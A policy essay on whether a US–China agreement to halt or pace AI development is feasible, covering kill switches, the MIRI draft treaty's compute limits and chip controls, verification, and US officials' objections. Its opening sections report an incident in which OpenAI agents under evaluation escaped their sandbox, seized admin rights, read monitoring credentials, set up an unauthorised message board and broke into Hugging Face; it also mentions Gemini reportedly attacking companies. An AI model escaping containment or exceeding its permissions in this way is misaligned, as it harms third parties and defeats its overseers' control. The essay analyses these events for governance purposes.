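# Whether an international agreement to halt AI can include China while the US administration opposes regulation

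## What it means to be able to halt AI

Halting AI means stopping AI systems from running, or stopping companies and governments from building new ones, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Some researchers and politicians want governments to gain the power to do this before they need it. The United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable systems, so most plans for a halt need both countries. However, US President Donald Trump's administration opposes international regulation of AI. The question of who can stop an AI system became practical in July 2026, when models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers.

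OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves, in a test environment that was meant to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of this environment, took over parts of the company's research network, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were looking for the answers to test questions, many of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they shared what they found on a message board they had improvised without permission.

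People at OpenAI had chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service; the security team repaired it and testing resumed. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not begin to stop the evaluation runs until 19 July. Hugging Face had meanwhile removed the intruder from its machines, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. For about a week, the only people who could switch off the models did not realise that the models were attacking another company.

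### Three levels of halt capability

A halt capability is the technical means and legal authority to stop AI systems from running or being trained, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Barnett and Scher (2025) draw a similar distinction in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* between an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI on demand, and a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of present AI development. They want both, but argue that people who doubt the need for a moratorium should still want an Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security. A government could accept that argument and help build an Off Switch without agreeing to halt AI.

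The lowest level of halt capability is a single company's kill switch, meaning its ability to throttle, suspend or shut down its own model. OpenAI plainly had one, since after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its researchers. It had also paused a different unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a kill switch is useful only if someone notices the problem and knows that the decision is theirs. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and staff who receive a top-level alert should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security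 team more than a day before the breach, but it had already improved its monitors with this incident in view, so the estimate is probably too favorable. A company also has to keep control of its own network, and in this incident the agents had gained administrator rights over a research cluster and had read the credentials of a security monitoring tool.

At the next level, a government orders the company to stop. The developer still supplies the means of stopping, but the decision no longer belongs to people whose business would suffer from it. The US Commerce Department used export law in June 2026 to shut off access to Anthropic models, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, would create an explicit shutdown power, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. These orders apply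 only within a government's jurisdiction, so the US and China cannot order laboratories in each other's territory to stop.

The highest level is the ability of several governments to stop together. Each needs the power to order a halt at home. They also need a common description of what has to stop, a common trigger, and a way to verify that the others have stopped. No group of governments has this ability today.

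### Stopping a model, a training run or research

OpenAI's conduct that summer also shows that "stop" can mean very different things. The quickest kind of stop is to end the computation that produces a running model's outputs. This is easy to reverse because the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, remain in storage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company took such a step straight after the incident. It paused its frontier models, its most capable ones, wherever they were running in research clusters and could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Fairly soon afterwards, it restored a more limited way for them to run code.

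Stopping a training run prevents the creation of a more capable model but leaves existing models in service. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Customers kept access to its products throughout, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and other research continued. OpenAI accurately described this as "pacing", which usually means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

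The company later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Few halts would stop all research, because much of it consists of small experiments and people thinking, which need little computing power and leave little for an inspector to find. This research also yields better training methods. If governments stopped large training runs for two years but left research alone, the first run after the halt would probably produce a much stronger model than the last run before it.

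### A model that nobody can recall

OpenAI could lock its research model away because it had kept the model to itself. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, cannot do the same with Kimi K3, because in July 2026 it released K3 as an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which is too much for a home computer, but any firm that can rent a few servers can run it.

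Moonshot can close its own online service, but this does not affect copies of the model. The Chinese government can order Moonshot to withdraw the model and companies in China to delete it, but copies in Brazil or Germany would keep running. Governments acting together could require the operators of large data centres everywhere to refuse to host it, though small private installations would still keep running. Even the most ambitious halt capability therefore does not cover a model already in circulation, but it can cover the next one if governments act before the developer publishes the weights.

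How much this matters depends on what the circulating models can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results of joint testing by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. The copies that can no longer be recalled are therefore less dangerous than the best closed models, but they can still do harm. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. If that lag continues, governments will have about four months between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed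 model and becoming available to everyone.

A halt that somehow removed every open-weight model would also remove models that defenders use. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion, the commercial American models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then did the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

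### Why the question turns on two countries

Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, which is the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Compute is concentrated in a few countries and companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world total.

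People still cite older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of AI computing clusters, which measured something slightly different, so comparing them with the newer estimate does not show that China's share has fallen by a third. The figure for China is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute, but the upper end of its range was more than five times the lower end.

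China's models are much closer to America's than its share of compute would suggest. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's testing institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the best Chinese model at the time, was about eight months behind and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared that finding with an independent index on which the gap had stayed about constant. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with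 US* (2026).

Taken at face value, these figures mean that if only the United States stopped, Chinese developers would catch up in well under a year and could then overtake American ones. If only China stopped, the frontier would keep advancing. Chinese developers may take longer to catch up than the figures suggest. US security agencies accuse them of extracting capabilities from American models by querying them on a huge scale, and to the extent that this is true, their progress would slow once they had nothing new to copy. No third country has a developer close enough to the frontier for these estimates to apply.

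### Four ways to include China

China could take part in a halt by joining a binding treaty, which would give it duties under international law and usually include a procedure for dealing with breaches. Such treaties can start with few obligations. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for governments and AI companies, points out in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits, and that the Montreal Protocol added them two years later.

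A government could also make a political commitment, a public promise by its leaders that no court or treaty body enforces. The US and China have done this for military uses of AI. They agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in major military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

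Parallel restraint requires no written agreement. Each government holds back its own developers, watches the other, and continues for as long as the other seems to be doing the same. Neither leader has to defend a concession at home, and either government can resume development without breaking a promise. But with nothing in writing, the two governments may have different ideas of what they are both refraining from.

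Finally, China could join only the technical work of agreeing on definitions, developing methods for testing models, and reporting accidents. Miailhe describes a network of national AI safety institutes that already does some of this, but does not list China among its participants. This work would not halt AI by itself, but it can supply the definitions and tests that a treaty, a commitment or tacit restraint would rely on. A government can take part in it while rejecting a halt.

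### The sceptical argument

Many people think that a halt including China is impossible under the present US administration. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, briefly made the case on Fox News in September 2026, saying that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, and in early October he rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

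Some people who want AI to slow down accept part of the case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September essay that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". His company had faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It once promised to pause training if its models advanced beyond its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, reasoning that a developer that pauses alone leaves AI development to those that continue.

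Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A halt that binds only one of the two countries fails, because the other carries on and takes the lead.
2. The US administration will not join an agreement that obliges it to halt.
3. The Chinese government will not accept such an agreement.
4. Neither country could check whether the other was complying.

The sceptic concludes that no workable halt agreement can include both the United States and China, and that one without both is not worth having. An American refusal, a Chinese refusal or the lack of any way to verify compliance would each be enough to prevent a joint halt. Anyone who thinks a joint halt is possible therefore has to answer all three objections, while someone who would accept a halt binding only one country can instead dispute the claim that it must fail.

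## What a halt agreement would require

Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a halt agreement depends partly on what it requires. It could require them to halt specified AI work as soon as it takes effect, or, like the Off Switch, it could create a power to halt that governments might never use. The sceptic's second and third premises concern only the first kind of agreement.

The most detailed proposal contains both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary on each article. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the Off Switch proposal. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, until it can be done safely, which might take decades. They describe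 their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise, and they concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else. They also think this would be necessary, because a halt covering only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

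### The limits on training

The draft measures a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform. It sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

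The ban would apply from the start and cover models of a size that companies already build. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. All of them could stay in service. The limit on further training is lower because many of these models have open weights. Governments can't recall them, but they can stop companies from using large clusters of chips to make them much stronger. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

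A company planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show its code and data to the technical body and use only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore prevent an American company from training a medium-sized model in Texas, and an American inspector could block a Chinese company's run in Beijing. The technical body could also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. It could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

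Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit how much computation goes into them because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### What a fixed limit allows over time

An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second if it runs at about 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a data centre with 100,000 of them would take about seven hours.

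Training methods also improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to produce a model of a given ability. The draft's commentary assumes that the number falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about six. At that rate, after two years the same 1,000 chips could train in 29 days a model that would once have taken 6 × 6 × 10²⁴, or 3.6×10²⁵, FLOP. At the commentary's slower rate, the model would once have taken 9×10²⁴ FLOP.

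Some of the best current models fall within this range. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). If a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect now and methods kept improving sixfold a year, companies could legally train models like some of these in about two years. After two years and seven months, methods would be 100 times more efficient, and a run within the limit could achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would by then achieve what 10²⁴ does now, and 16 H100s can finish such a run in about a week.

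Progress would probably be slower than this during a halt, because some of it comes from experiments on large models, which the agreement would ban. But the calculation still shows why a higher limit, though more politically convenient, would achieve little. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The draft lets governments lower the limits as methods improve. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep a limit in place after it had become too loose.

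OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, perplexity or pretraining loss. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower score means a better model. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in method. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes developers can agree on common limits based on it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it would be a useful additional measure, but points out that scores depend on the test data and on how each developer divides text into units, so companies are hard to compare.

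Kaplan's objection is more serious for treaty drafters. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904. Yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The draft treaty avoids this mistake because it counts reinforcement learning as training.

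Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies. This would track danger better than any single number, but it would give two rival governments more to argue about than a count of operations, which both can calculate in the same way.

### Restrictions on research

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computation works only if research slows too. Governments would have to ban or supervise research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

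Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would restrict it mainly because of the steady improvement in methods described above, but they also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven. A similar advance during a halt could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

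They think the research ban is feasible because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. However, many more people understand the basics, and a small group working on an unconventional approach would not need a famous laboratory or many chips. I expect the ban would slow large organisations far more than small ones.

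In the United States, the ban would also face a constitutional obstacle. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Nobody knows whether the First Amendment allows this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. China's government would face no comparable challenge in its courts, though the United States would find it harder to tell whether China was enforcing the ban.

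### Control over chips

The draft would enforce a halt mainly through its rules about chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to house every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility that it has declared to the technical body. Companies would keep ownership and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors and monitoring devices would then check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity could not be determined. The draft also allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely.

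The two countries would give up different things under the same rules. The United States has far more chips to declare, and its companies would lose the advantage those chips give them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead. China would have to open its data centres to American inspectors and abandon its attempt to overtake the United States, but it would gain an equal vote and easier access to hardware. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other under monitoring, which would reverse the American policy of withholding the most advanced chips from China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need both governments' consent.

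Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory, and most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections and considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty although it is not a party.

### Enforcement between the two leading members

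Under the draft agreement, members would first refuse to sell chips to a country outside the coalition and could then impose sanctions. The draft is weaker against the United States or China. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The consensus rule also appears to apply to a finding that a member has broken the agreement.

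Each government would then have to enforce the agreement itself. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and says that this may require pre-emptive action to prevent superintelligence. Both governments would be signing a text that could justify an attack on their own data centres. Some such deterrent may be unavoidable without a higher authority, but it gives each side a reason to fear the other's mistakes as well as its cheating.

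The complaints process could also be too slow to stop a violation. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, but a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. So inspectors already at the site would have to notice the run and get it stopped.

### Entering in stages

Because neither government is ready to accept all this, Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They note that arms control has often developed this way. For example, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

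Countries could also declare their chips in steps. They might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. Intelligence agencies can find the largest sites easily, so this order would give them time to prepare for the harder searches. It would also give a dishonest government time to hide its smaller clusters.

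A staged approach requires little of either country at first, but AI keeps improving during the stages. If a model with dangerous capabilities already exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train its successors. According to the draft, this would probably require more intrusive monitoring.

### How the agreement would end

A government is more likely to accept a halt if it knows how the halt can end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have shown over several years that they can make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project. These conditions are demanding, and people could disagree for years about whether they had been met.

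In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for a model in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. A period without serious AI accidents sounds more relevant, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident, and a good record with restricted models is weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, but nobody has yet specified how much progress would be enough.

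Finke therefore recommends an agreement that runs for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions, which the parties would have to approve. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end. Once they had agreed on conditions and met them, they would raise the training limit gradually.

Under Finke's plan, either country could end the halt by refusing to extend it, whereas under the MIRI draft, either could prolong the halt by vetoing a higher limit. A government that fears a permanent restraint would prefer Finke's terms, while one that fears a sudden resumption by its rival would prefer the draft's. Finke's plan also limits computation without banning research, so methods could keep improving during the halt. If they improved threefold a year for all five years, each operation would achieve 243 times as much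 by the end, and removing the limit all at once could cause an enormous jump in capability.

Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The notice period is based on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, but many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under another. China would face the risk that a new American president could end the arrangement before their first summer in office.

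### Designs that ask for less

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signers believe that companies are close to fully automating this research and that doing so would be dangerous. Their request would not oblige anyone to halt or slow down. The US would have to back the work, and China would have to join it for the tools to function between the two countries. The tools could eventually give the two governments the power to halt development, but the statement is too general to show what that power would consist of.

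The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tried to make the idea more precise. It found good evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be, so it proposed a conditional plan. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as making AI safer, strengthening society's defences, or bringing existing AI to more users.

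AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. IFP suggests that pacing might only need to prevent daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026. This makes the plan easier to accept for an administration that values speed. But IFP leaves the thresholds for later analysis, and incentives don't give any government the authority to stop a company that prefers to continue.

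The plan would require more of the United States than of China. The United States would spend at least $84 million a year on its AI testing institute and help to build a data centre whose activities outsiders could verify. The two countries would use their official dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification. Meanwhile, the United States would tighten its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend its lead, which IFP argues would give it more time and leverage. Chinese officials could easily see the plan as a request to help manage a race while the United States makes it harder for China to win.

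Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, borrows more directly from nuclear diplomacy. In it, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University offer separate American and Chinese perspectives on acceptable military uses of AI. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

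These proposals would require both governments to keep certain decisions in human hands and to answer a military hotline. They cover only how armed forces use AI, so companies in both countries could keep training models of any size. The hotline might also go unanswered. Chinese officials did not answer American calls over an existing crisis line when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, The Straits Times notes. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the two governments' plans for dialogue and incident reporting as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without restraining them. A military hotline is also such a measure, and could be an early step toward a stronger agreement.

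A design between these proposals and the full draft would keep the draft's rules on chips but drop its bans on training and research. Companies could continue developing AI. Both governments would know where the large clusters were, have inspectors there, and be able to agree to switch them off, but neither would be obliged to. The US administration would not have to promise to stop American companies, but it would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and China would have to accept American inspectors in its own. If the Executive Council kept its consensus rule, either government could block a joint shutdown by voting against it.

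## Why the US administration refuses international regulation

US officials have rejected international control of AI since the first month of Trump's second term. Their statements are the main evidence for the sceptic's premise that Washington will not join an agreement that requires it to halt. But the statements concern several different arrangements, and officials have been much firmer about the United Nations than about a deal with China.

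### What officials have said

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He mainly criticized European regulation, and the United States did not join the more than 60 countries that signed a joint statement (Associated Press, 2025). Vance also warned against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries", according to *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025). He conceded, however, that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025).

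Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a broader position at the UN Security Council that September. He said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). The United Nations transcript shows that he then said progress depends partly on "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". He was objecting to international institutions, and his wording left room for governments to make agreements with each other.

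In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence", by which he means AI in general. He also said that law enforcement could "rein things in" if necessary, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). On 29 September, the day he hosted AI executives at the White House, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and promised not to support calls for "guardrails", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

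On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", but added that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah. He met Xi later that day. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", though he had rejected guardrails within the previous eight weeks. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the guardrails with China would be or how they would apply.

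### Objections to international bodies

Some of the administration's reasons have little to do with China. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that AI rules should suit the needs of particular people, so each country should write its own. He prefers different rules for different industries and uses. He also worries that central control in the name of safety would help tyrants, and that fear of AI could make the world give up the technology's benefits, as he thinks happened with nuclear power for decades.

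According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, the Chinese Communist Party regards UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence abroad. An American government therefore has good reason not to give the UN authority over its companies.

However, the UN had not set up such an authority. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither of which can regulate. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied to Kratsios that regulation would remain with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Kratsios's concern still had some basis, because Panama's foreign minister called at the same Security Council meeting for an international regulatory framework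 covering both the development and the use of AI.

A halt agreement could avoid most of these objections. The United States and China could make one without the UN and enforce it through their own laws. Even under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the United States would keep a veto.

### The race with China

Trump's favourite argument against regulation is that "whoever wins AI, wins". With Chinese models only months behind, this is a good objection to strict rules that bind only Americans, but a much weaker one to a halt that would stop Chinese companies too.

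The United States could still lose from a joint halt, depending on where negotiators set the limit. If the limit were well above today's best models, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it and caught up with the Americans. A limit far below today's models would roughly preserve the American lead at first, because companies could keep using the models they had already trained. But American companies would benefit less from their much larger supply of chips.

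Trump also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which many supporters of a slowdown doubt. If they are right, the first country to build such a system may lose control of it, and the race is a poor reason to hurry. His argument therefore depends on his belief that the risks are small.

The administration has not always put the American lead in AI first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, which would help Chinese developers catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, KJZZ reported, and Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only older chips.

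Joint work could also reveal American secrets. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he would rather not integrate the two countries' work on AI, because this would open up the American lead to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He might worry about inspections of code and training data like those in the MIRI draft. But counting chips in a data centre reveals far less, and a warning about an escaped AI agent need only include enough for the other government to recognise and stop it. Safety research is harder to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon.

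### Doubts about the danger

Trump told the General Assembly that the people who once predicted death from global warming within 12 years were now predicting that AI would kill everyone, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Kratsios speaks of "so-called existential risk". Some scepticism is reasonable because past predictions of disaster have often been wrong, but the climate comparison is about the people giving the warnings and doesn't help us judge what AI can do.

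Trump and David Sacks, his former AI czar, also question the motives of AI executives who want regulation. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would protect his company from newer rivals. These objections seem to conflict, since the same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt a company and protect it. Sacks's is the stronger one, because large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. But an executive's warning about AI can be true even if he profits from it.

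The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had attacked three companies in the spring, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). Companies have already lost control of AI agents on a small scale. But none of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, and Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months is a forecast.

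The administration has acted on the more modest danger. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. When Trump announced the joint guardrails in November, he said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He had called the whole concern a hoax in September, but he no longer sounded as if he believed that.

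### Leaving it to the companies

On Fox News on 20 September, Kratsios said that companies worried about their own technology could simply stop, and that nobody needed to force them. A week earlier, Sacks had told them in writing to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Companies can hold back a particular model, as OpenAI did on 28 September when it postponed Astra 6.1 because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

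Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because stopping development altogether is much more expensive. American companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, so they could need the government's permission.

Kratsios's advice also conflicts with Trump's promise to stay ahead of China. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for a slowdown. If all three companies followed his advice, the United States could lose its lead, and if only the most cautious one did, less cautious companies would be at the frontier.

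The administration's alternative to regulation is the voluntary accord that Trump and the executives signed on 29 September, which relies on internal controls and outside auditors. When asked whether it was binding, Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). The accord does not cover the Chinese developers that Trump worries about most.

### Trust and verification

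Of these reasons, only Sacks's remark that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" directly concerns a reciprocal deal. He contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The two countries reached agreements then despite their distrust, so his case depends on whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. The Associated Press reported no technical argument from him that they could not.

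If he is right about verification, he has a strong case. American employees, journalists and courts would probably expose an American company or agency that cheated. China has fewer independent people who could expose a secret project, so an unverifiable halt would constrain the United States more than China.

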